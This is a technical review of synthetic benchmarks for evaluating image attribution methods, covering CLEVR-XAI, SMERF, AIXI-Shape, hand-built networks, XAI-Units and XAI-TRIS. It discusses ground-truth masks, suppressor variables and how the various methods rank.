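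Asking different questions about the same scene exposes methods that ignore the model. An edge detector returns the same map for every question, so it can't be right for all of them. If it marked all the solids evenly, the target's share would be about 0.16, because the target covers 428 pixels on average and all the solids together cover 2,654.

Arras and colleagues generated 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. They made the masks by rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for every object. For simple questions, the mask covers the target object.

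For complex questions, it is less clear which objects count as relevant. Every question comes with a small program that finds the answer step by step. If a question is about the things that are the same size as the shiny sphere, the program selects the shiny objects, picks out the sphere among them, and then selects the other objects of its size. Arras and colleagues derive three masks from such a program. The strictest contains only objects that the program has to identify individually, in this case the sphere. The next also includes the last non-empty set of objects found, in this case the others of the same size. The broadest includes every object selected at any step, so it adds the remaining shiny ones.

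The tested model was a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image locations, taking the question into account. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. The table gives the average scores on correctly answered simple questions.

| Method | Share on target | Hits on target | Share on large targets (over 1,000 pixels) | Share on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
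| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
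| DeConvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Uniform map | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.16 |

Excitation Backprop is equivalent to LRP with a rule that passes on only positive contributions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

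Comparing the first and last columns shows where the misplaced attribution goes. Integrated Gradients puts 97% of its attribution on objects but only 71% on the right one, so about a quarter goes to distractors, much like the leakage in SMERF. Gradient puts more of its misplaced attribution on the empty grey plane than on the other objects.

The methods ranked in much the same order on complex questions. LRP's share was 0.82 with the strictest mask and 0.91 with the broadest, while Integrated Gradients' share was 0.67 and 0.87, respectively. These increases are weak evidence about the methods, because the broadest mask is more than twice as large on average.

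The scores are also somewhat higher than an ordinary user could expect, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings and way of combining colour channels by looking at its results on the simple questions, which an ordinary user can't do. Integrated Gradients got a share of 0.71, but only 0.27 with the usual black baseline. SmoothGrad's share would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend.

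LRP's first place deserves some caution because Wojciech Samek, one of the benchmark's makers, told BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, that he helped to develop LRP. But LRP also did comparatively well in SMERF, which comes from an unconnected group. The results of the two benchmarks differ more for Guided Backpropagation, which ranks in the middle in this benchmark but among the weakest methods in SMERF.

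Arras and colleagues did not separately test whether the network used the target object. They argue that it must have done so when asked about a colour, since the colour is visible only on the object, and the scores on these questions were similar to those on other questions. This is reasonable for colours, but extending it to other questions relies on the attribution methods under test. A network asked about a shape could use the object's shadow, which the masks leave out. Arras and colleagues could settle this by rendering the scene again without the shadow and checking whether the answer changes.

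*Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) also objects that the approach works only for models that answer questions, and that it checks where the attribution falls but not whether each element gets the right amount of importance.

### Small shapes and coarse maps

Grad-CAM ranks last partly because the feature maps it uses are too coarse for small objects. The Relation Network roughly halves the width and height of a 128 by 128 pixel image four times, so its last feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to about 18 by 18 pixels, or about 330 in total, while a small target covers 189 pixels on average. Even if Grad-CAM picked the best cell, much of its attribution would fall outside the object.

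Large targets reduce this handicap. On objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's hit fraction rises from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as Gradient's. But its share is still only 0.29, and across all the simple questions it puts two thirds of its attribution on the empty plane. Arras and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM also does poorly because it averages the gradient over the whole feature map and so loses information about where the gradient was strong.

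Some of Grad-CAM's drop in SMERF may likewise come from its coarse grid rather than from the harder rules. Kim and colleagues needed a bigger network for the complex rules, and it downsamples the image four times instead of three. If Grad-CAM used the last convolutional layer, as it normally does, its cells were at least 16 pixels wide under the complex rules, about twice as wide as under the simple ones. The small box is 4 pixels wide.

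Whether a benchmark should penalise coarse maps depends on what the maps are for. Blur is a fault when someone is looking for a tiny lesion, but acceptable when they only want to know which of two objects mattered. A benchmark for the second purpose should use shapes larger than a grid cell and leave generous gaps between them. Reporting scores by element size, as Arras and colleagues do, shows how much a method's score depends on size.

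### When the evidence is something missing

If a network predicts "no cross", the reason is that there is no cross anywhere in the image, so there is no particular region for a mask to mark. Attribution share makes this problem worse because it divides by the total attribution. A very faint map therefore gets the same score as a strong map with the same pattern, and a blank map has no defined share.

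Most benchmarks leave out cases where the object in question is absent. Teneggi and colleagues score only positive images. Arras and colleagues exclude complex questions about whether something exists when the answer is "no". Kim and colleagues don't calculate a share for relevant elements that aren't in the image, so under Complex-FR only three of the twelve buckets test whether a method finds the right place. The other nine test only whether it avoids the letter. These benchmarks therefore barely test how well attribution methods explain negative answers, which matter in practice, for instance when a model reports that a scan shows no tumour.

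Tjoa and Guan keep their empty class, but their formulas give every map zero precision and recall on an empty image, even if the map is blank. This happens because the ground truth for an empty image is zero everywhere, and only non-zero pixels can count as hits. About a tenth of the images are empty, so if the averages include them, as the description suggests, even a perfect method can't score above roughly 0.9.

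One solution is to give each class its own visible shape, as Simple-NR does with A and B, so that every image has something to highlight. But this allows the same shortcut as in the example with triangles and circles. A network that detects only the B, and predicts "A" whenever it finds none, would be right in all eight labelled buckets. Whoever builds such a test should also run the trained network on images without a letter. If it confidently predicts "A" for those, it may not be using the A at all.

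## Giving shapes known amounts of influence, and making sure the model uses them

A binary mask shows where the evidence lies, but not whether a shape counts for or against the prediction, or by how much. Simple shapes allow a stricter test, because researchers can write the labelling rule as a formula and calculate what each shape should contribute. But these contributions are the correct ground truth only if the network has learned that formula.

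### Evidence for and against a class

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a convolutional network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more pixels in an image. The images measure 65 by 65 pixels, and the frames vary randomly in number, size and position. A frame's pixels should therefore get positive attribution for the class of their own shape and negative attribution for the other class. In one test image, the squares cover 270 pixels and the only circle covers 180. The network correctly chose the square class, and the circle should get negative attribution for that class because the network would have been more certain without it.

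Attribution share can't test this, because it ignores signs. Mamalakis and colleagues instead report the correlation between each map and the ground truth, which is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a map gives +1 to every frame pixel. Its attribution share is 1, but if the ground truth is +1 on the squares and −1 on the circle, the correlation is 0.19. In a second image, where the circle covers 342 pixels and the squares cover 255, the correlation would be 0.14.

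One popular variant of LRP got correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 on these images, no better than that indiscriminate map. It passes back only positive contributions, so every pixel ends up with the same sign as the class score it starts from. All the frames therefore came out positive when the method explained the chosen class and negative when it explained the rejected one. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP reached 0.5 to 0.6, with mostly correct signs but a lot of noise. A composite version of LRP, which keeps negative contributions in the last layers but drops them in the convolutional ones, did best, at 0.8 to 0.9. A benchmark score for "LRP" is therefore hard to interpret unless the rule is named.

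The colours of the images also helped some methods. Frame pixels have the value 1 and background pixels 0. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline and most versions of LRP then gave the frames, whose pixels were now 0, no attribution except at their outlines. These methods in effect multiply by the pixel's value, so a pixel of value 0 gets a score of 0 even if it affects the prediction. This flaw makes them look accurate on a black background, which should get no attribution anyway. SMERF and many other shape benchmarks use black backgrounds. Repeating the test with inverted colours would show how much a method's results depend on the black background.

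### From a formula to pixel values

Mamalakis and colleagues specify only the sign of each pixel's influence. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, also specify its size. Their AIXI-Shape dataset has images of 128 by 128 pixels with circles, squares and crosses, at most two of each. A second dataset, AIXI-Color, contains only circles, in three intensities. The simplest of their formulas is a weighted sum:

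F = 0.55 g₁ + 0.27 g₂ + 0.18 g₃

Each g is the number of shapes of one kind, scaled so that one shape counts as 0.5 and two count as 1. The network has to output F itself, a number between 0 and 1.

If an image has one circle, one square and one cross, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 respectively, the output should be 0.5 × (0.55 + 0.27 + 0.18) = 0.5. Removing the circle would lower it by 0.275, the square by 0.135 and the cross by 0.09.

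The ground truth gives every pixel in a shape the weight for that kind of shape. If each shape covers 20 pixels, the pixel values add up to 11 for the circle, 5.4 for the square and 3.6 for the cross, for a total of 20. Dividing by 20 turns the map into a probability distribution with 0.55 on the circle, 0.27 on the square and 0.18 on the cross.

Two scores compare this distribution with an attribution map that has also been scaled to add up to 1. The overlap score (MIN) adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel, so a perfect score is 1. The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) is the least work needed to rearrange the map's values to match the distribution, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. A perfect EMD is 0.

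Suppose a map puts a third of its attribution on each of the three shapes. The overlap is 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.78, and the other 0.22 has to move to the circle. If the other two shapes are 40 pixels from the circle, the work is 0.22 × 40, or about 8.7 pixels, which is 0.05 of the image's diagonal. A second map has the right proportions among the shapes but spreads half of its attribution thinly over the background, and that half has to move 30 pixels on average.

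| Map | Attribution share | Overlap (MIN) | EMD, as a fraction of the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even across the three shapes | 1 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Right proportions, half on the background | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

Attribution share would give the first map full marks. The new scores do register its wrong proportions, but the penalty is modest.

The ground-truth pixel values are inexact because shapes in AIXI vary in size and the formula doesn't account for this. If the circle covered 12 pixels and the square 36, the circle's values would add up to 6.6 and the square's to 9.7, although the square has only half the circle's influence. Dividing each weight by the shape's area would fix this.

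Another formula applies a sine function to each count, so the first circle adds 0.39 to the output and the second only 0.16. One circle then has 2.9 times the average influence of two squares, but the ratio based on the fixed weights is still 2.0.

### Thirteen methods on weighted shapes

*Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, from the same group, places the AIXI shapes on three sets of textured backgrounds and applies thirteen methods with their default settings. The table gives the lowest and highest average across the three sets for nine of the methods.

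| Method | EMD (0 is best) | Overlap (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| LRP | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Gradient | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 to 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.39 to 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
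| RISE | 0.30 to 0.91 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

The paper concludes that methods that propagate the output back to the pixels, except SmoothGrad, are the most faithful, and that methods that hide parts of the image are the least faithful. The gap in EMD is large enough to take seriously. But we can learn little from these results about whether the methods assigned the right amount of influence to each shape. The best overlap in any of the three sets was 0.25, while a map that ignored the weights and marked the shapes evenly got 0.78 in the example above. Most of the lost overlap must therefore come from attribution that missed the shapes or clustered on a few of their pixels.

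Some of the EMD values are also too high to be distances across the picture. RISE spreads its attribution so widely that the map can't lie nine tenths of the diagonal away from the shapes on average. The paper's formula includes a second term that penalises a difference in total attribution, which may have raised the score.

Guided Backpropagation's top rank is surprising, since it was among the weakest methods in SMERF. Both scores treat maps as probability distributions, which can't contain negative values, so they don't penalize a method for handling negative evidence badly.

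### Right answers from the wrong formula

The AIXI datasets depend on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' argument that a network that estimates the formula correctly must have learned the formula's weights. This is nearly true for the weighted sum. Removing the circle from an image produces another ordinary AIXI image, so a network that estimates both correctly must lower its output by 0.275 when the circle is removed.

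The argument fails for their classification task, where the label is 1 if g₁ − 0.5 g₂ is at least zero. If g₁ counts circles and g₂ counts squares, with at most two of each, the label is 0 only when there are squares and no circles. One circle and two squares give a value of exactly zero, so the label is still 1. Changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.01 leaves every label the same but makes the ground truth for a square's pixels fifty times smaller. A network therefore cannot learn from these labels which weight is correct, and it could reach perfect accuracy without counting anything.

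Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked their ground truth against trained networks, using a modified LIME. They treated each shape as one patch and, because an image has at most six shapes, could try all 2⁶ = 64 ways of removing some of them. The resulting maps were close to the ground truth, with an EMD of 0.07 to 0.09. Although LIME is itself an attribution method, the check is less circular than it looks, because removing whole shapes in every combination is a set of interventions and most of the altered images look like ordinary training images. It is decent evidence about whole shapes but, like SMERF's buckets, not about the pixels within them.

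LIME was the trusted reference in that check but then ranked near the bottom in the comparison of thirteen methods. This is probably because its patches matched the shapes exactly in the check but came from default settings in the comparison.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a starker example in *AttributionLab*, using redundant evidence. They trained a network to 100% accuracy on just two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Either the centre object or the edge object is enough to tell the images apart, and the designed evidence includes both. Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two versions, one with only the centre object and one with only the edge object. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the edge objects alone but fell to 50%, no better than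 guessing, with the centre objects alone.

Suppose the centre object covers 100 pixels and the edge object 20, and the mask includes both. A map that correctly marks only the edge object gets an IoU of 20/120, or 0.17, while one that wrongly marks only the centre object gets 0.83. Both maps have an attribution share of 1, so neither metric ranks the correct map higher.

With only two training images, the experiment shows that a network can ignore designed evidence, but not how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network ignored the centre completely, which is slightly more than accuracy can establish, because an object there might shift the class scores without changing which class scores highest. Comparing the scores would show whether it does.

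### The objection from Rawal and colleagues

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, turn this problem into a general principle they call model relativism, under which the explanation that scores best should be able to change when the model changes. A ground truth fixed for each image violates this principle. They single out image benchmarks, where a map often counts as good if it marks the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package that makes synthetic tests for time series, summarizes the criticism that such a ground truth fails to reflect the model's learned decision boundary.

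Baer also mentions the usual defence, that an accurate model probably relies on the planted feature. This argument fails when the generator leaves other differences between the classes, such as in average brightness. Benchmark makers still rely on it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, from May 2026, assumes that the regions its trained model uses match the masks of its coloured shapes.

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a test that uses no ground truth. For each data point, it takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds other data points with the most similar values on those features. The explanation scores well if the model's outputs for these neighbours match its output for the original point. In each of ten comparisons involving models that an adversary had altered to hide their use of a protected attribute, such as sex or race, AXE rated the accurate explanations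 above the misleading ones.

Those experiments used tabular data, and AXE would be hard to apply to the images here. When shapes move at random, the same pixel position means something different in every image, so neighbours chosen by a few pixels are of little use. AXE would also fail on the two images from AttributionLab, because it measures whether a feature predicts the network's output, not whether the network uses it. The centre object always appears with the same edge object, so it predicts the output perfectly. An explanation that marked only the centre object would get a perfect score, even though the network apparently ignores that object.

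The principle is sound, but it applies only to masks that come from the data alone. It doesn't rule out synthetic tests whose ground truth comes from interventions on the tested model, as in the 2026 framework paper by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, or from weights set by hand.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a convolutional network by hand instead of training it. In their main test, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels.

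The model's basic part detects a particular whole number using ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. For example, ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5) is 0 when x is at most 4 and 1 when x is at least 5. Subtracting ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 6) from this leaves a 1 only when x is 5. Three such detectors, for a pixel's red, green and blue values, recognise one colour. Later layers add up the detections, so each colour's score is the number of pixels of that colour. A final softmax step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

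Each pixel of the winning colour therefore raises that colour's probability, and each pixel of another colour lowers it. With two colours and scores of 12 and 10, the leading colour has a probability of 0.88. One more pixel of the other colour lowers this to 0.73. The ground truth is +1 for pixels of the winning colour, −1 for pixels of the other colours and 0 for the background.

Trained networks respond erratically to unfamiliar images, and Zhang and colleagues imitate this too. They add channels that switch on whenever a pixel's colour is neither the background colour nor one of the colours to be counted, and these channels feed into the later layers through random connections. Black (0, 0, 0) switches them on, because the background is (20, 20, 20).

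A method passes if its F1 score exceeds 0.5. The failures were quite specific:

- Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline and passed with the true background colour as the baseline. Occlusion also failed with black patches and passed with patches of the background colour.
- LIME's result depended on how it cut up the image. It failed with one segmentation algorithm, passed narrowly with a second and passed comfortably with a third.
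- DeepSHAP found the coloured pixels but mixed up their signs. It passed when the score ignored signs, and failed on positive and negative evidence separately.
- Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, passed on positive evidence against a blurred ground truth.

The black baseline that Zhang and colleagues used for DeepSHAP may have caused some of its sign errors. They don't report a run with the true baseline, but DeepSHAP got most of its signs right in the test with circular and square frames, where the baseline matched the background.

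The ground truth also depends on which output the method explains. Before softmax, the winning colour's score is its pixel count, so pixels of other colours don't affect it. Zhang and colleagues applied occlusion to that score, so there was no negative evidence to detect.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check the deletion and insertion scores that many papers use for photographs. They ranked eight methods by each score and compared the results with the ranking based on the known ground truth. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order. For insertion, the correlation was 0.42 without the erratic channels and 0.02 with them. For deletion, it was 0.61 without them and 0.47 with them. These figures are rough because they come from only eight methods, but a correlation near zero for insertion is a serious problem for the papers that depend on that score.

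### Negative and absent evidence

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023), Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev built a network that follows logical rules. Its images are grids of nine cells, each of which can hold a small pattern. One class requires the pattern in two particular cells, another in exactly one of those two, and a third requires it to be missing from four cells. Brandt and colleagues derived the ground truth by tracing influence back from the output through the known weights.

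The compactness and completeness metrics score positive and negative evidence separately. Compactness is a kind of precision, and is low when a method gives attribution to pixels that shouldn't receive it. Completeness is high when the values on the pixels that should receive attribution are close to the true values.

| Method | Compactness, positive | Completeness, positive | Compactness, negative | Completeness, negative |
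|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation do reasonably well on positive evidence, but they wrongly label many pixels as negative. An unsigned score would hide these errors. Grad-CAM scores 1.00 for negative compactness only because the formula gives a perfect score to any method that never returns a negative value, so its completeness of 0.19 is more informative.

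The methods had even more trouble with evidence that consists of a pattern being absent. When an image belonged to its class because the pattern was missing from four cells, no method fully marked those cells. This is because the weights make the "not present" unit subtract the pattern detector's output from a constant input of 1. When the pattern is missing, the detector is off, and most methods pass nothing back through a ReLU that is off, so the attribution stays with the constant and never reaches the pixels. For the class that requires the pattern in exactly one of two cells, only DeconvNet, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of LIME based on Shapley values) gave any attribution to the empty cell. Brandt and colleagues point out that DeconvNet did so without capturing the cell's role.

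Grad-CAM made a different mistake by marking every copy of a pattern, even in cells that the rule doesn't use. This happened because Grad-CAM averages over the whole feature map, and the network filters by position only in later layers.

Even when a network's weights are set by hand, researchers must still choose how to divide credit among the patterns. When a rule requires two patterns, Brandt and colleagues give each one full influence, while Shapley values would split it between them. For patterns that are present and count in favour of the class, they also multiply the detector's weights by the pixel values. This resembles the calculation in Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which may partly explain why those two methods performed best.

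### Do hand-built networks resemble trained ones?

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue for hand-built models by comparing them to unit tests, the small checks programmers write for individual functions. Each of their seven generators for tabular data comes with a small neural network that has one known behaviour, so a wrong attribution must come from the method rather than the model.

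In one of these tests, the value zero carries meaning, as a heart rate of zero would. On the hand-built network, Gradient × Input had an average squared error of 11.9, while DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP had no error. Mamalakis and colleagues found the same problem with white and black pixels. On a trained network, DeepLIFT's error rose to 0.35, but the network's predictions had an error of 1.1, so it is unclear how much of the 0.35 comes from DeepLIFT.

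Another test exposed a bug in Captum, a widely used software library. DeepLIFT's error on a hand-built classifier averaged 62.9, which Lee and colleagues traced to a misplaced normalisation step in the library. Correcting the step's position reduced the error to zero. On the trained version of the same classifier, the faulty code had an error of only 0.002, so the bug would probably have gone unnoticed in a benchmark with trained networks.

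The image tests in XAI-Units use trained networks, so a low score could again be due to either the attribution method or the network. With a balanced mix of backgrounds, three methods put about 95% of their attribution on the foreground object for a convolutional network and about 70% for a transformer. The methods may work less well on transformers, or the transformer may have used the background.

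The main objection to hand-built networks is that success or failure on them may not carry over to trained ones, and Lee and colleagues' own results support this objection. In one test, some features cancel the effect of others.

| Method | Error, hand-built network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |

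Shapley value sampling performs far better than the other two methods on the hand-built network but worst on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the hand-built network sets the gradient to zero at a single point, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons, so some of the signal gets through.

Zhang and colleagues give their networks irregular weights and a realistic size to make them more like trained ones. One has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, but they accept that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network, and they haven't built a transformer. They argue that developers present attribution methods as suitable for any network of a given type, so failure on a single network is a counterexample, though passing doesn't prove that a method works on others. This is fair, but people who use these methods care about trained networks, and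 a failure that occurs only in an artificial circuit needn't worry them much. Hand-built networks are best for finding bugs and explaining failures. The results for cancelling features are a good reason not to use these networks to rank methods.

### Checking a trained network

Most benchmarks will keep using trained networks, but their makers can at least check what the network relies on. As a compromise, some tests with grids of photographs alter a trained network so that certain cells can't affect the output. The table shows what the main options would reveal about the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on centre and edge objects.

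| Check | Result for the centre and edge objects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 100%, so nothing looks wrong | Any other rule that gives the same labels |
| Accuracy on held-out combinations | 50% with the centre object alone | Influence too weak to change the label |
| Interventions on single images | The change in the class score when the centre object disappears | Redundant elements, if removed one at a time |
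| Hand-set weights | The builder decides which object counts | Differences from trained networks |

SMERF reports accuracy separately for each bucket, which is similar to the second check, although its training images included the same combinations. Interventions give more detail because they measure the amount of influence in each image, and benchmarks with objects made of removable parts use them to produce the ground truth itself. Both checks can involve images unlike the training data, such as the centre object without its partner here. Adding such images to the training set would avoid this, but it would also change what the network learns, because it could no longer rely on the edge object alone.

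Removing one element at a time can miss redundant evidence, as with the images of six crosses in the test of h-Shap. The safe procedure is to try every combination, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did with the AIXI shapes.

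## Putting shapes on noisy or natural backgrounds

Most of the tests so far show their shapes on black or another uniform colour, which is rare in photographs. The easiest way to make these tests more realistic is to keep the shapes and change the background. The designers still draw each shape, so its mask stays exact.

The background must not reveal the label. If most circles appeared on grass and most squares on sand, a network could classify the shapes by the colour of the ground. A correct attribution map would then highlight the ground, while the ground-truth mask would mark the shape. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* avoids this by giving all classes the same distribution of *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds.

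A large network can also memorise individual pictures. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 scenes, each used once with a randomly chosen shape. No kind of scene is tied to a particular shape, but the network can still learn that the beach with the striped umbrella had a triangle on it. If the same pairs appear in the test images, this network will do as well as one that uses the shapes. Testing on new scenes makes memorising useless, so high test accuracy becomes better evidence that the network relies on the shape. Pasting every shape onto every training scene would remove the accidental pairs.

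To compare two backgrounds fairly, researchers also have to keep the shapes equally large and visible. They need to train a separate network for each background, because photographic backgrounds would be out-of-distribution for a network trained on black ones. A difference in scores may therefore come from the networks as well as from the attribution method.

### SMERF on baseball stadiums

Kim and colleagues repeated SMERF, their test with a letter and two boxes, on random colour noise and on photographs of baseball stadiums. They trained new networks for all seven labelling rules. On the stadium photographs, the networks reached 99% accuracy for both simple rules and 93% to 99% for the complex ones.

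Attribution shares fell on both backgrounds, but more on the stadiums than on the noise. Kim and colleagues looked at each method's worst bucket, the combination of elements on which its relevant share was lowest. On the stadiums, this share was far below the pass mark of 0.5 for every method, even for the simple rules.

Some of this drop follows from how the score is calculated. The large box covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels. If every pixel in the box scores 1 and the others average only 0.025, the background holds half the attribution and the share is 0.5, although a viewer would still see a bright box on a faint background. A share below 0.5 can mean that the method marked the wrong element, or just that it spread a little attribution over a large area of grass. Kim and colleagues explain the lower shares as noise from the background.

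Black backgrounds, like those in the test with circular and square frames, hide this haze for methods that multiply by the pixel value. Kim and colleagues treat their original results as an optimistic upper limit.

The results for complex rules are less certain, because Kim and colleagues give only one accuracy figure per rule for the stadium networks. Under Complex-FR, where both boxes must be present, accuracy was 93%. If all the errors fell into one of twelve equal buckets, the network would be wrong on 84% of that bucket, and the ground truth for it would be meaningless. The simple rules leave much less room for this, so the attribution methods' failures under those rules are more convincing.

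### How an uninformative pixel can help a model

A background that doesn't predict the label can still be useful to a model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two features, which we can picture as two pixels:

- pixel 1 = s + d
- pixel 2 = d

Let s be 1 if a shape is present and 0 if it isn't, and let d be the lighting, which varies from image to image. Pixel 1 lies where the shape would be, and pixel 2 is plain background.

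If pixel 1 has a brightness of 4, there may be a shape in light of strength 3, or no shape in light of strength 4. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 leaves exactly s, which resolves the ambiguity. Yet pixel 2 alone gives no information about the shape, because the lighting is the same on average with and without one. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it lets a model suppress noise in another feature.

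The perfect model here has a weight of 1 on pixel 1 and −1 on pixel 2. Gradient would return those weights, so after dropping the signs it would rate the pixels as equally important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes a similar two-feature problem and shows analytically that most of the methods it studies give the suppressor some importance.

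Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. Gjølbye and colleagues call it a false positive because they want an explanation to show features statistically related to the label. They worry about how people will read the maps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the baseline for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who saw "sex" highlighted could wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly notes that a model may use a protected attribute only to remove its influence from other features.

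The opposing view is that a map should show what affects the model's output. If a clerk enters the wrong sex for a patient, the diagnosis may change, and a map that left out this feature would not show that risk. Raising pixel 2 from 3 to 4 while pixel 1 stays at 4 similarly changes the model's output from "shape" to "no shape". *Scrutinizing XAI* accepts this distinction, and lists only the first feature as related to the label but both as influential in the model.

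The second view is the right one for a benchmark that measures fidelity. The model uses pixel 2 as evidence, even though the pixel wasn't designed to be evidence, and an intervention would confirm this. A benchmark built on the first view instead measures whether a user could learn something about the label from the highlighted pixels.

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, a method for that question. It starts from a local explanation such as LIME's and replaces each weight with a measure of how closely the feature varies with the explanation's approximation of the model's output. In the two-pixel example, the output is s, which is unrelated to the lighting, so pixel 2 gets zero. PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods on two benchmarks with suppressors, but the masks in those benchmarks contain only features related to the label, which favors PatternLocal because it was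 designed to highlight such features.

The same calculation can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores. A third pixel that also equals s but has a weight of zero would be perfectly correlated with the output, so it would get as much importance as pixel 1. AXE, the test that uses no ground truth, has the same weakness.

### Tetrominoes on three kinds of background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark to measure the effect of suppressors. Its shapes are tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from the game Tetris, and its images are 64 by 64 pixels. There are 40,000 images for each combination of labelling rule and background. The network has to tell two classes apart by one of four rules:

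| Rule | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | T near the top left | L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | As above, but the T scales the background instead of being added to it | The same with the L |
| Rigid | T anywhere, in any of four orientations | L anywhere, in any of four orientations |
| XOR | T and L, both added or both subtracted | T and L, one added and the other subtracted |

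The background is either white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, or correlated noise, which is white noise after heavy blurring, or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. Except under the multiplicative rule, the image is a weighted sum:

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

Correlated noise creates suppressors. A pixel just outside the shape has nearly the same background value as a pixel just inside it, so a network can subtract one from the other to reveal the shape, as in the two-pixel example. This doesn't work with white noise, because neighboring pixels are uncorrelated.

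Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and, under the linear rule only, a linear model. They scored the maps mainly by attribution share and by a version of the Earth Mover's Distance on which 1 is perfect. Scores were usually lower on correlated noise than on white noise, most clearly in attribution share under the rigid rule. No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed to ignore suppressors, did well under the linear rule and best of all under XOR, but worse when the shapes could move.

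Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different maps. Under the rigid rule, methods scored higher on the convolutional network than on the fully connected one, although both were accurate. So a ranking of methods on one network may not hold for another.

The drop on correlated noise is weaker evidence about suppressors than it looks, because the shapes were not equally visible. Clark and colleagues chose α separately for each rule and background so that the models would reach at least 80% accuracy. Under the rigid rule, α was 0.575 on white noise and 0.375 on correlated noise, so the ratio of shape to background, α/(1 − α), fell from 1.35 to 0.60. A shape less than half as strong might well get less of the attribution even without suppressors. Clark and colleagues mention fixing the visibility for all scenarios instead, which would make this comparison cleaner.

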